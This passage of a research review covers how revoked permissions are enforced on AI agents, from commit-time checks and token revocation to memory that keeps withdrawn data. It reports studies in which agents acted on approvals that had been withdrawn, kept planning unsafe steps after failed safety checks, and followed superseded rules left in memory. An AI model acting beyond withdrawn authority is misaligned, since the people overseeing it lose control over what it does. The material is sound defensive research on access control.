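| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused many of its requests as possible cybersecurity misuse, so its results come from a selected group of tasks.

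The first column partly reflects the experiment's design. Without a signal or status tool, the agent had no way to discover 22 of the 36 changes, so any of those tasks it finished, it finished without authority. But it could have discovered the other 14 changes with its ordinary tools, and the four models with full results still each completed between 8 and 13 of those 14 tasks without authority.

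Notices nearly eliminated the problem for GPT, Fable and Sonnet. They helped Qwen less, largely because it often sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the model called it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12, while Qwen never did.

Other researchers' results also depend on the model and the situation. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, gave three newer models 100 simulated retail cases each. The models never carried out the rejected action in the 300 runs with a rejection, but they left the approved work unfinished in 7 of the 300 matching runs with an approval. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, got worse results when a safety step, such as a scan before an upload, failed. In 68 runs, the agent kept planning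 unprotected actions after receiving genuine evidence that the requirement wasn't met. Their four models included older ones such as GPT-4o mini, and a failed scan isn't the same as a revoked approval.

### Twelve revoked releases

The next experiment used OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, and left publication decisions to the service. In two tasks, agents had to fix old bugs in Requests, a Python library, test their work and publish it. After the agent had read the approval for the production system, the owner revoked that approval without telling the agent. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each attempted both tasks twice under every condition, giving 12 runs per condition.

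When the publishing service checked only the state of the code repository, it accepted all 12 production releases whose approval had been revoked. When it also checked the approval in the same transaction, it accepted none. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent instead published to a staging system, which had its own approval and was listed in the instructions as a fallback, and in the other run it stopped. With both checks, the service still accepted all 12 releases in runs without a revocation.

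The code in the revoked releases passed its tests, so anyone who measured only task success would have counted those releases as successful. The agents could have looked up the approval's status, but none did so before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even when nothing had changed, so their runs provide little evidence about either kind of check.

An approval check isn't enough if it happens too early. In another experiment, agents sent 300 requests to change a ticket while a separate service held the approvals. For each combination of check and timing, every request had the same outcome, whichever model sent it.

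| Check | Approval revoked before the check | Approval revoked after an initial check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Change made | Change made |
| Ticket version only | Change made | Change made |
| Approval and ticket, shortly before the change | Refused | Change made |
| Reservation used in the same transaction as the change | Refused | Refused |

All the methods made the change when a valid approval existed. In the last row, the revocation always came before the approval service issued the reservation. A later revocation would have had no effect until the reservation expired.

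### When the model has no chance to react

Some frameworks leave no opportunity to notify the model of a change. LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it. After approval, it runs the call without reading the approval or the outside state again. Santos-Grueiro changed either the approval or the outside state during the pause. In 23 runs, LangChain carried out all 28 writes that were no longer authorised. Even a perfectly obedient model couldn't have prevented these writes, because it had no turn between the change and the write. In matching runs with CommitGate's check added, the system refused all 28.

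Deng and colleagues found the same weakness in another framework, Agno. A user approved a bank transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then broke the condition, but the transfer still went through in all four cases with each model. In four more cases per model, the user withdrew one transfer and approved a different one, but Agno carried out the old transfer before it processed the new message.

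An agent's own actions can also invalidate an approval it has received. In another LangChain test, all five models put two changes to the same ticket into one message, and a person approved both while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval. LangChain made both changes, while CommitGate's version refused the second. The approver may well have wanted both, in which case the refusal only added work. After the refusal, three models obtained a new approval and the other two left the second change undone.

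The policy affects how often such refusals happen. The policy in this test linked each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so it blocked writes even when somebody had edited only a field that the agent never read. A company could instead list only the fields that matter to the approver as premises.

### Helping the agent continue after a refusal

A check at the commit point stops an unauthorised action whatever the model does, but it doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. In Santos-Grueiro's 18-task study, the agents could regain authority in 42 of the runs with a check, for example by renewing an outdated fact. GPT did so in 30 of them and Qwen in 9.

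Telling an agent how to proceed after a block can help it complete its task safely. Ma and colleagues built ARGUS, a system that blocks an action until the agent has met every safety requirement. In tests where a safety service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks safely when ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 when ARGUS also sent a message listing the missing requirements and how to meet them. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Companies therefore have reason to use both methods, because the check provides the security and the message helps the agent find a permitted way to continue.

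On average, CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median time for the first check, compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy. The whole process took 47 to 57 milliseconds, so the choice between the two programs hardly affected the total time. Running the services on separate machines added another 2.4 to 3.0 milliseconds.

Competition for the same record has a larger effect. When 16 workers tried to change one record at the same time, only one succeeded, because its change made the record version in the other 15 reservations out of date. Longer reservations didn't help, and the other workers would have had to start again.

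### Tests by other researchers

Santos-Grueiro is the sole author of both papers and designed both systems and most of their tests, so independent evidence is especially valuable. Ma and colleagues tested the same principle with ARGUS. They scripted 112 operations in which authority had changed since the agent made its plan, for instance by revocation, expiry or a new policy. The operations covered files, uploads, database queries and payments. A version that relied on the authority at the start of the session rejected none of them, while one that checked again just before each effect rejected all 112. The second version also completed all 16 legitimate recoveries in which authority remained valid.

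*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) compared narrower and broader checks on 10,302 tool calls from AgentDojo. A program changed the circumstances after approval, which made 4,403 of the calls invalid.

| What the system checks | Invalid calls carried out |
| --- | --- |
| Everything, but only at the time of approval | 100% |
| The action, at the commit point | 60.5% |
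| The authority, at the commit point | 39.0% |
| Both, at the commit point | 0% |

Every method carried out all 5,899 valid calls. However, the changes were artificial and matched the facts that Shu's system was built to check.

Shu's system did worse on attacks that other researchers had designed. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) checks that security information survives as it passes between the parts of an agent system, and it comes with a set of 2,560 attacks. Shu's system let through 25% of them. Shu's reconstruction of an earlier commit-time design, labelled "CommitGuard-faithful", let through 44.5%, and *CONTINUITY* let through none. Santos-Grueiro, who treats the reconstruction as a version of commit-time authorisation, objects that it used a different policy and a different way of making changes. The attacks also involve facts outside that policy, such as where data came from.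 But when Santos-Grueiro ran *CONTINUITY*'s published code, it accepted an outdated permit, which was for version 7 of a ticket that had already moved to version 8.

These failures all happen because a check at the commit point covers only the facts its policy lists. For example, the check would let the accounts agent approve the payment it had prepared before its role changed, unless the company had added a premise that somebody else prepared the payment.

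These outside tests support the principle of checking at the commit point, but they don't confirm the results for PORTICO or CommitGate, because none of them used either program.

### Effects that came before the revocation

Revoking a permission stops later actions but does not undo earlier ones. In the timeout task, the agent's edit to the serialization file remains after the grant ends. Commit-time authorisation likewise does not cover information that an agent has already disclosed. A company can sometimes compensate for an earlier action, for instance by reversing a payment, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that no later action can undo a disclosure to outsiders. The survey recommends recording which version of a grant authorised each operation, so that a company that revokes a grant can at least list what the agent did under it and decide what to correct.

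## Revocation when work has already been sent to other services

A service may keep acting on an agent's request after the company revokes the agent's permission. Suppose the accounts agent has put a payment in a bank's queue, scheduled a reminder for Friday and given a translation service a copy of its token with narrower permissions. Ending the agent's process leaves all three in place. The bank could still stop the payment if, at the commit point, it checked what the company currently permits the agent to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* concludes that what a revocation can prevent depends on how far each operation has progressed.

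*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* compares several signals that a company might take as proof that an agent has stopped:

| Signal | What it establishes | What may still act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A service confirms a cancellation | The service received the request to stop | The work itself, and any jobs it has started |
| The agent's process ends | That process has stopped | Remote tasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs |
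| The issuer revokes a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, requests that services have already accepted |
| One service reports no open work | Nothing is outstanding at that service | Messages on their way between services |

By design, cancelling a task in the Model Context Protocol does not guarantee that it stops. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a server that follows the July 2026 rules for long tasks acknowledges a cancellation and handles it later, so the task can still complete. Khan found that in tested agent frameworks, a cancelled or timed-out run could still have effects afterwards.

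### What revoking an OAuth token guarantees

A program using OAuth commonly presents an access token with each call and uses a refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way to revoke these tokens. It requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If a server can't revoke access tokens, an agent whose refresh token has been revoked can keep making calls until its current access token expires.

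How quickly an access token stops working also depends on its form. Some tokens only refer to a record on the authorisation server. The service has to look up that record on every call, so a revocation can take effect at the next call. Other tokens are self-contained, so a service can check them without contacting the issuer. To stop such a token before it expires, the issuer has to notify the service separately. The 2013 standard defines no format for this notification and suggests short-lived tokens as an alternative.

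The server returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for one that was never valid. If a company submits the wrong token by mistake, it will see a success code while the token it meant to revoke keeps working.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol from the OpenID Foundation that can send notice of a revocation in near real time. But it describes revocation as largely unsolved for tokens that agents have narrowed offline and passed along a chain, because there is no clear mechanism for notifying every holder.

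Revocation can be slow even within one company's systems. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, deleted a Google API key in each of ten trials and sent three to five requests per second until they stopped succeeding. The keys kept working for between about 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. The decline was erratic, with 79% of requests succeeding one minute after deletion in one trial and 5% in another, probably because the deletion had reached some of Google's servers but not others. API keys are simpler credentials than OAuth tokens, but their revocation has to spread across servers in the same way.

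Leon works for a security company, Aikido, but the method is simple enough for others to repeat. Two other kinds of Google credential stopped working much sooner, one in about five seconds and the other in about one minute, so Google's size doesn't seem to make the long delay unavoidable. Google first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

### How many calls a delay allows

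The harm that a delay permits depends on how fast the agent works. If an agent makes v calls per second and its token remains valid for T seconds after the revocation, it can make up to

v × T

unauthorised calls. A person who makes one request per second could make 60 in a minute, while an agent that makes 100 per second could make 6,000. With a Google key that survived for 16 minutes, even an agent making one call per second could try 960 times, though some servers would refuse.

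*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) used a simulation to compare four ways of limiting this exposure. The agent made 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and the company revoked the agent's permission at the start.

| Method | Upper limit on unauthorised calls | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token expires after 60 ticks | calls per tick × lifetime | 6,000 |
| The agent's permission is due for a check every 23 ticks | calls per tick × (delay + interval) | 2,400 |
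| The issuer notifies the agent, with a delay of 5 ticks | calls per tick × delay | 500 |
| The token allows 50 calls before renewal | number of calls | 50 |

The results match the formulas exactly because the simulated agent works at a constant speed. The comparison slightly favours periodic checks because it uses a delay of one tick for them and five for notification. With a five-tick delay for both, periodic checks would allow 2,800 calls.

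The limit on calls is the only one of these bounds that doesn't grow with the agent's speed, but its advantage disappears when agents are slow. In a second simulation, ten agents in a bank each acted in about half of the ticks. Notification allowed an average of 14.9 unauthorised calls, expiry 29.9, the limit on calls 32.3 and periodic checks 35.3.

A limit on calls also needs a trustworthy counter. A hijacked agent could ignore its own count, and if five services count separately, a token for 50 calls could permit 250. Parakhin adds that an attacker could choose the 50 most harmful calls. One large payment may do more harm than thousands of searches, so a company should set the limit according to what the calls can do.

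### Old permissions and new content

When permissions are stored on many servers, updates can cause trouble by arriving late or in the wrong order. In *Zanzibar*, Pang, Cáceres and colleagues describe how Google handles this in the system that checks permissions for services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The system, also called Zanzibar, keeps copies of more than two trillion access lists in tens of data centres, and some copies lag behind others.

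In one example of what Google's engineers call the "new enemy" problem, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new material. Bob should never see that material, but if his request reaches a server with an old copy of the list, the server may apply the old permission to the new content. In another example, Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Charlie then moves documents into it. The documents take their permissions from the folder, so a server that processes the move before the removal may let Bob read them.

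Zanzibar prevents it with a consistency token, called a zookie:

1. Zanzibar gives every change a timestamp. If one change could have influenced another, the earlier change has the lower timestamp.
2. When Charlie saves the new material, Zanzibar checks Charlie's permission against the latest list. It returns a zookie that contains the current timestamp.
3. The application stores the zookie with the new material in a single step.
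4. When Bob tries to read the document, the application sends the zookie to Zanzibar, which must use a copy of the list at least as recent as that timestamp.

The three times therefore satisfy

time of Bob's removal < time of the new content ≤ time of the list used for the check.

Any list recent enough for the new content must include Bob's removal. Zanzibar doesn't need the latest list for every request, so it can answer most of them from a nearby copy. It completes more than 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds.

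For an agent that has lost access to the supplier contracts, this protects contracts that someone adds or changes afterwards. A server with an old list might still briefly show the agent an unchanged contract. To prevent that too, the company can take the zookie that Zanzibar returns for the revocation and require all later checks to use permissions at least as recent as that zookie. Neither use of the zookie affects an outside service that keeps its own copy of the permissions.

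### Sending every call through a broker

A company can avoid waiting for tokens to expire by sending every tool call through one broker. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* issues the narrower tokens used for delegation and checks each agent's token at every call. When the company revokes a token, the broker rejects it and every token derived from it, starting with the next call.

The developers compared this broker with a set-up in which all agents shared one broad token and the model decided what to do. They tested four attacks: tricking an agent into misusing its permissions, stealing a token, gaining permissions beyond the task, and taking over a helper agent with excessive access. All four succeeded against the shared token and none against the broker. The broker also resisted 11 direct attacks, including an attempt to use a token derived from a revoked one, and rejected all 200,000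 random or altered tokens.

In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked helper had access to an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, compared with all 8,100 when it held the shared token. This gap depends on the number of tools in the simulated company, since adding more would raise the second figure but not the first. The useful result is that the broker limited the helper to actions within its task. The helper could still misuse those actions, so one whose task includes sending payments remains dangerous.

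Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, although a broker on another machine would add network delay. The protection depends on reliable proof of each agent's identity. When the developers let an attacker present the victim's identity, the stolen token worked. The developers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, but they tested a separate program of about 160 lines.

The broker controls only calls that have not yet passed through it. If it allowed the accounts agent to queue a payment at 9:00 and the company revoked the token at 9:05, the bank could still make the payment at 9:10.

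### Closing every route from one authority

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes a protocol for work already spread across several services. It is meant to establish root-scoped quiescence, a state in which no service will accept further actions that rely on the withdrawn authority. For the accounts agent, the root might be the finance manager's grant. Each root has numbered epochs, and every job, token and message records the epochs of the roots it relies on.

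Suppose the manager's current epoch is number 7. The protocol works as follows:

1. The service that keeps the grants records that epoch 7 has ended and moves the root to epoch 8. In the same transaction, it fixes a list of the services involved and of all messages that agents have already sent under epoch 7.
2. From that moment, it refuses to create, pass on or enlarge any permission under epoch 7. Jobs that already have permission can still act, because the other services haven't yet reacted.
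3. Each service on the list installs a barrier by adding an entry to its own log. It rejects every action under epoch 7 that comes after this entry, and issues a receipt for each open action that it accepted earlier.
4. The services account for every message between them. Each message has a unique identifier and must have exactly one outcome: a listed service accepted it, a barrier stopped it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
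5. Each service signs a report, and a program combines the reports into a verdict.

A barrier can't take effect everywhere at once, so a bank might accept a payment just after epoch 7 ends but before its own barrier is in place. The protocol allows such a payment but requires a receipt for it. Whether a payment came before or after the barrier depends only on the order of entries in the bank's log, so the services' clocks don't have to be synchronised.

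Step 4 is necessary because two services can each truthfully report that they have no open work while a message is travelling between them. Counting messages wouldn't be enough, since one lost message and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged. If S is the set of messages that the services report sending, F the list fixed in step 1 and E the set of messages with a recorded outcome, the protocol requires

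S = F = E,

with each message appearing once in each set.

The program returns one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Quiescent | Every barrier is in place, and the reports account for all old work and messages |
| Not-Quiescent | The reports show that some old work is still open, or that an action got past a barrier |
| Indeterminate | Nothing is known to be open, but some evidence is missing or contradictory |

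Only "Quiescent" produces a certificate. If a service doesn't answer, the program never treats its silence as success, however long the company waits.

### A worker with two authorities

In the paper's main example, a remote worker (a program that carries out jobs for others) has permission from two roots, A and B. Under A's authority, an agent has queued a message and made a reservation with a service. The company wants to end A's authority. It receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process end, but the worker then picks up the queued message and completes the reservation.

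The company could cut off everything that descends from A, including the worker, but this would also stop the worker's jobs for B, whose permission is still valid. If the company leaves the worker alone because B still supports it, the job that began under A can go ahead even though nobody approved it under B. VERA's graph method, described earlier, correctly lets the worker keep its access but doesn't deal with jobs the worker has already received.

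For each job, the protocol records which combinations of roots would be sufficient and which one the job is using. The record lists {A} and {B} if either root is enough, but only {A, B} if the job needs approval from both.

When A's epoch ends, a job that uses {A} can continue only if the system switches it to {B}. The system must first confirm that B's permission is current and covers the same remaining operation. It then makes the switch in one step and issues a receipt. The switch can't give the job any wider effect. A job that needs {A, B} has no valid combination left, so it must end unless the service accepted its action before the barrier.

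### Tests on a local system

The developers tested the protocol in 17 cases on a single computer, without contacting any real provider. The actions were harmless records in a local file. Some cases compared ways of stopping a job that the worker had already scheduled. The worker confirmed the cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

| What the company did | Late actions accepted |
| --- | --- |
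| Cancelled the job | 2 of 2 |
| Ended the epoch and cancelled the job, without a barrier | 1 of 1 |
| Ended the epoch, installed a barrier and cancelled the job | 0 of 2 |

Ending the epoch only stopped new grants, so the barrier was decisive. The barrier also worked when the system restarted and when an old process was still using outdated information. Other cases covered unanswered messages, missing barriers and a switch from A to B.

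All 17 cases had the outcome the developers had specified beforehand. A separate checking program, which shared no code with the main one, confirmed every result. The developers then altered the records in 44 ways, for example so that a message appeared to be sent after the epoch had ended, and the checker rejected all 44 altered versions. They had recalculated the records' digital fingerprints each time, so the checker couldn't detect the changes just by finding a mismatch.

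These tests are good evidence that the program follows its own rules. They can't show whether banks, mail services and other providers could supply the necessary barriers and receipts, or how long a company would wait for a verdict. The developers also prove that the protocol never issues a false certificate, but the proof assumes that the list of services is complete, and a scheduled job on a forgotten server could be missing from the list and still act.

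### Services that can't be certified

Some services can't provide the evidence the protocol needs. Suppose a mail service accepts a message to send on Friday but offers no way to look it up, block it or make it expire. The message may still be waiting, or the service may have lost it. The company sees the same thing in both cases, so no program can reliably tell them apart. The correct verdict is "Indeterminate", and it may never change.

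An expiry time can resolve the uncertainty if the service enforces it and the company allows for differences between clocks. The expiry must also cover the work, not just the token. A token that expires in five minutes won't stop a job scheduled for Friday if the service has already accepted the job and won't check the token again.

A company could send future requests to such a service through its own gateway and install the barrier there. It could also keep the scheduled messages itself and send each one only when it is due. Revocation would then stop everything that hasn't left the gateway, but the company still couldn't certify what happens to requests the service has already received.

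## Data an agent keeps after its access is withdrawn

Withdrawing an agent's access to data achieves less than removing a tool, because the agent may already have copies of the data. An agent that loses its payment tool can make no more payments through it. But if a company withdraws its accounts agent's permission to read supplier contracts, prices from those contracts may still be in the agent's context (the text the model receives with each call), its long-term memory, a summary it wrote or a file in its working folder. The monitor will refuse the agent's next request to open a contract, but the agent can still answer questions about prices from any copy it kept.

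A company that withdraws access may have any of three aims:

| Aim | What it takes | What can still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop future reads | Remove the permission to read | The agent uses or passes on what it has already read |
| Stop further use or disclosure | Check where data came from each time the agent uses or sends it | Someone else reads the copies in the agent's memory |
| Erase the copies | Find and delete every copy and everything derived from it | People and services that already received the data keep it |

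### Rules about where data may go

Hicks, Tse and colleagues (2005) point out in *Dynamic Updating of Information-Flow Policies* that access control restricts who gets data but not what they do with it afterwards. An information-flow policy covers both by labelling each piece of data and stating where data with that label may go. The usual guarantee, noninterference, is that a secret never affects what an unauthorised observer sees. If a program runs twice with the same public inputs but different secrets, the observer must see the same output both times.

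This definition assumes that the policy never changes. Hicks and colleagues give the example of a file that two employees may read. The company fires one and hires a third person, who should get access. The newcomer's access would be a leak under the old policy, and the fired employee's earlier access would be a leak under the new one. They therefore propose "noninterference between updates", which requires a program to satisfy noninterference for as long as one policy is in force and restarts the test whenever the policy changes.

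An update can also arrive in the middle of a task. In another example from Hicks and colleagues, a program checks once that an employee belongs to a division and then keeps showing that employee the division's records. Their method uses permission tags to mark the rules that running code still relies on, and delays any update that would break one. This keeps the program consistent, but a company may not want an urgent revocation to wait for an agent to finish its task. The delay can also reveal private data if those data determine whether the update has to wait.

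### A path that neither policy allows

Starting the test afresh leaves a gap between policies. Swamy, Hicks and colleagues (2006), in *Managing Policy Updates in Security-Typed Languages*, illustrate it with a patient, Pat, and a doctor, Phil, who doesn't treat Pat:

1. Pat's policy lets the staff of a clinic see Pat's health data, and a program copies Pat's symptoms into the clinic's records.
2. Pat leaves the clinic and withdraws the staff's access.
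3. Dr Phil joins the clinic's staff, who may read the clinic's records.
4. The program copies the clinic's records, including Pat's symptoms, into Dr Phil's own file.

Let A be Pat's data, B the clinic's records and C Dr Phil's file. The permitted flows are

- old policy: F₁ = {A → B}
- new policy: F₂ = {B → C}.

The first policy allowed the data to be copied from A to B. The copy stayed in B after that rule was withdrawn, and the second policy then allowed it to be copied to C. The union of the two policies contains a path from A to C, although neither policy does alone. Each copying step obeyed the policy in force at the time, so noninterference between updates doesn't rule out this flow.

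The accounts agent could also leak data it kept from before its access was withdrawn. On Monday it reads the supplier contracts and writes some prices in its notes. On Tuesday the company withdraws the agent's access to the contracts and lets it share its notes with an outside bookkeeper, who then sees the prices. Removing access can't by itself create a new leak of this kind, but a reorganisation that also adds access can.

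Swamy and colleagues address this in Rx, a programming language whose policies can change while a program runs. A programmer can group several steps into a transaction and state which permitted flows the transaction relies on. If an update removes one of those flows before the transaction ends, Rx keeps the new policy but undoes the transaction's changes to memory. In the example, this would remove Pat's symptoms from the clinic's records before Dr Phil arrived. An agent system could undo changes to the agent's notes in the same way, but it could not take back an e-mail the agent had already sent.

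Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015) note in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* that Rx prevents such flows only when the programmer asks for a suitable transaction. Rx's formal definition of security still accepts them. Of the nine definitions the paper compares, five accept these flows and only one always rejects them.

A ban on all such flows would also block harmless ones. In Broberg and colleagues' example, a program may store a user's text in a database only after removing two kinds of malicious code from it, one after the other. A company might likewise let an agent turn confidential contracts into an anonymous price index and publish the index.

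### Labels, current rules and clean contexts

To close the gap, a system can keep a label on each piece of data that records its origin, and judge that origin by the policy in force when the agent uses the data. If origins(d) is the set of sources that went into a piece of data d, the agent may send d to a recipient r only if

for every source s in origins(d), the current policy allows s → r.

The prices in the accounts agent's notes would keep the label "supplier contracts". The bookkeeper may read the notes but not the contracts, so the monitor would block the prices from reaching the bookkeeper. This labelling rule also works for the company that replaced an employee, because the file keeps its label when the list of permitted readers changes.

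The main drawback of labelling an agent's outputs by source is excessive caution. A language model mixes everything in its context, and nobody can reliably tell which source influenced a given sentence, so a cautious system has to label each output with every source the model has seen. After reading ten folders, the agent could write only to people with access to all ten, unless someone reviewed and released the harmless results. The labels must also stay attached through every copy, summary and transfer to another agent.

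Applying the current policy to data the agent already holds can also interrupt legitimate work. If the agent loses access to the contracts halfway through a payment run, it may be unable to use prices it has already looked up. A company could instead apply the policy that was in force when the agent read the data, so that revocation affects only later reads. Broberg and colleagues show that either choice can be right. Once an intelligence agency has released a file to the military, the military may reasonably read it again. But a former magazine subscriber shouldn't be able to download an issue again after their subscription ends.

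Sending the same data twice can reveal it again if the recipient has forgotten the first message. *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (2015) discusses such recipients as "forgetful attackers". An agent that starts each session with an empty context is forgetful in this sense, so a system shouldn't resend withdrawn data just because the agent once had it.

A simpler remedy is to restart the agent with a clean context. *RAMPART* (2026) offers a selective alternative, which assembles the model's input before each call and can leave out a withdrawn block of text. No instruction can then make the model reveal the block, because the model no longer receives it. But if the agent has already repeated information from the block, such as a price, in a message or a plan, the system has to remove that text too. A full restart is more thorough, but it also discards unrelated work, and it fails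 if the new session loads the old memory.

### Erasing what the agent wrote down

Deleting a document from an agent's memory doesn't delete what the agent derived from it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented secret, let the system summarise the agent's memory, deleted the original record and then asked the agent for the secret. The agent, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, revealed it in about two thirds of cases. Matching agents that had never received the secret never produced it.

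The summary in this test copied its sources word for word, so the complete secret remained in memory by design. In a harder version, memory held only the secret's three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them, so a search for the complete secret would have found nothing to delete. Three small models still reconstructed the secret in 62–99% of cases.

Saleh and colleagues then deleted or rebuilt every summary that listed the deleted record among its sources. After that, no agent recovered a secret. They had a complete list of sources for each summary, which real systems may lack. A different safeguard stopped the agent from writing the exact secret back into memory but couldn't remove what was already there.

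Information is harder to remove when it's spread through ordinary conversation. *MemCut* (2026) tests this with 456 invented secrets, each supported by other remarks. After the original disclosure was deleted, a language model chose ten of 20 candidate remarks to delete as well. The remaining remarks still revealed 39–76% of the secrets. The main difficulty was that many of the relevant remarks weren't among the candidates.

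Searching by content for data to delete can catch what a list of sources misses, but it may remove too much. In *MemLeak* (2026), which covers memories containing text and images, deletion by recorded source reduced leaks from 48.7% to 12.0%. Using a second model to look for images related to the deleted facts then cut leaks to 2.0%, but it flagged 21% of the remaining images for removal.

Keeping permanent records can conflict with deleting data. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that if an agent's memory is designed so that nobody can alter past entries, nobody can delete one on request. Yet a company needs some permanent records, such as who prepared each payment. The company can reduce the conflict by logging which document an agent read without copying the document's contents into the log.

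### Old rules that stay in memory

Some memory systems keep outdated records and mark them as no longer valid, so that people can still consult the history. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether agents still receive and follow such records. They stored an old rule that permitted a harmful action, such as sending personal data to outside suppliers, and a newer rule that prohibited it. An agent then received an ordinary question, retrieved records from memory and chose a safe or an unsafe action.

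The study tested five memory systems and nine models in nine scenarios, with ten trials for each pair of scenario and model. In direct insertion, the researchers stored the two rules in the system's own format and marked the old one as revoked where the system allowed this. In indirect insertion, they supplied plain text stating that the rule had changed, and the system had to identify the outdated record.

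| Memory system | Direct insertion | Indirect insertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphiti | Returns the old rule by default | Marks the old rule in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| mem0 | Withholds the old rule by default, but returns it if a setting is changed | Marks it in none and keeps both rules |
| langmem | Deletes the old rule | Marks it in none and keeps both rules |
| cognee | Deletes the old rule | Marks it in none and keeps both rules |
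| Zep | Not available | Marks it in 6 of 9, but hides the mark from applications |

The paper's conclusion that no system enforces revocation in every case is more accurate than the abstract's overstated claim that none enforces it by default. With direct insertion, three of the four systems tested withheld the old rule from the agent. But when the change was only described in text, every system missed it at least some of the time or didn't tell the application.

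The main figures for unsafe actions come from Graphiti and from mem0 with its normal protection switched off, the two set-ups that returned a marked rule. Both returned the old rule in all 81 pairs of scenario and model, and ranked it above the new one. Retrieval doesn't depend on which model later reads the result, so this amounts to nine scenarios out of nine. Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with mem0, but in none when mem0's protection was on.

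The rate was 81.0% in the four scenarios whose instructions did not mention the action and 12.9% in the five whose instructions forbade it, although the two groups also differed in other ways. It ranged from 15.0% to 60.0% across models. The agents received the text of both rules without dates or marks, so even a stronger model would have had to guess which one applied.

Shen and colleagues compared several defences on the same 1,620 trials:

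| Defence | Unsafe actions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43.1% |
| Tell the agent to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check the chosen action against the current rule | 18.1% |
| Filter out marked records before the agent reads them | 0% |

The check in the third row had an unrealistic advantage because it received the text of the old rule. The filter works only if the system has marked the record and lets the application see the mark.

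The filter also failed once an agent had written its decision to memory. A further test on Graphiti used runs in which an agent had followed the old rule and stored its decision as a new record, which had no revocation mark. Later agents took the unsafe action in 72–83% of runs despite the filter. When Graphiti's own software decided what to store, it kept few of these decisions as current records, and the rate of unsafe actions was 8–13%. In the same way, a price from a withdrawn contract could reappear in a note that no longer mentions the contract.

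Having a second agent review the first offers little protection if both read the same memory. When the first agent had acted on the old rule, a reviewing agent with its own question also chose the unsafe action in 341 of 354 runs. Applying the filter to every agent's memory reads prevented all of these unsafe choices.

Shen and colleagues also propose a guard that withholds marked records and looks for pairs of records that contradict each other. If it can tell which record is older, it withholds that one. With indirect insertion, it eliminated unsafe actions on mem0, where no marks existed. On Zep, where applications can't use the ordinary filter, the guard found only 4 of 14 revoked records, and agents still acted unsafely in 315 of 810 trials, compared with 364 without the guard. The guard can also hide valid information, and in one mem0 set-up it withheld 6 of 24 current records.

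This study tests superseded rules left in memory, not withdrawn access to data, so none of its scenarios examines whether an agent reveals a document it is no longer allowed to read. However, the results show that marking a record as revoked isn't enough if the software that retrieves it ignores the mark.

### Memory shared by people with different permissions

*GateMem* (2026) tests disclosure more directly. Its simulated assistants use one shared memory to serve several people with different permissions, in medical, office, education and household settings. The 91 long conversations include deletion requests and changes to facts and permissions. Each of the 2,218 test questions placed within them measures one of three things: whether the assistant helps someone entitled to an answer, withholds protected information, or avoids recalling deleted information.

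The overall score multiplies the three success rates. If U is the share of legitimate questions answered correctly, A the rate of access failures and F the rate of forgetting failures, the score is

U × (1 − A) × (1 − F).

With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the office setting, the results were:

| What the assistant receives | Correct answers (U) | Access failures (A) | Forgetting failures (F) | Overall score |
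| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
| Retrieved passages | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0% |
| Retrieved passages, with access rules applied | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0% |
| Records from mem0 | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 28.8% |

Access rules helped here, but they sometimes removed information that people were entitled to. In the medical setting, the same model answered 91.4% of legitimate questions correctly with the whole history and only 37.1% with rule-based retrieval. Access failure rates were almost equal, at 10.4% and 10.9% respectively. However, in medical tests with GPT-4o mini, supplying the whole history used about 4,040 tokens per question, compared with 1,150 for rule-based retrieval.

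The failure rates may overstate actual leaks because *GateMem* counts a plain refusal to discuss deleted information as a failure, even if it reveals nothing. The assistant must instead say that it has no memory of the information. Some real leaks were subtle. For example, an assistant might decline to repeat a deleted instruction but confirm it when asked a yes-or-no question. The test covers only what assistants reveal, so an assistant that passes may still have the deleted data in storage.

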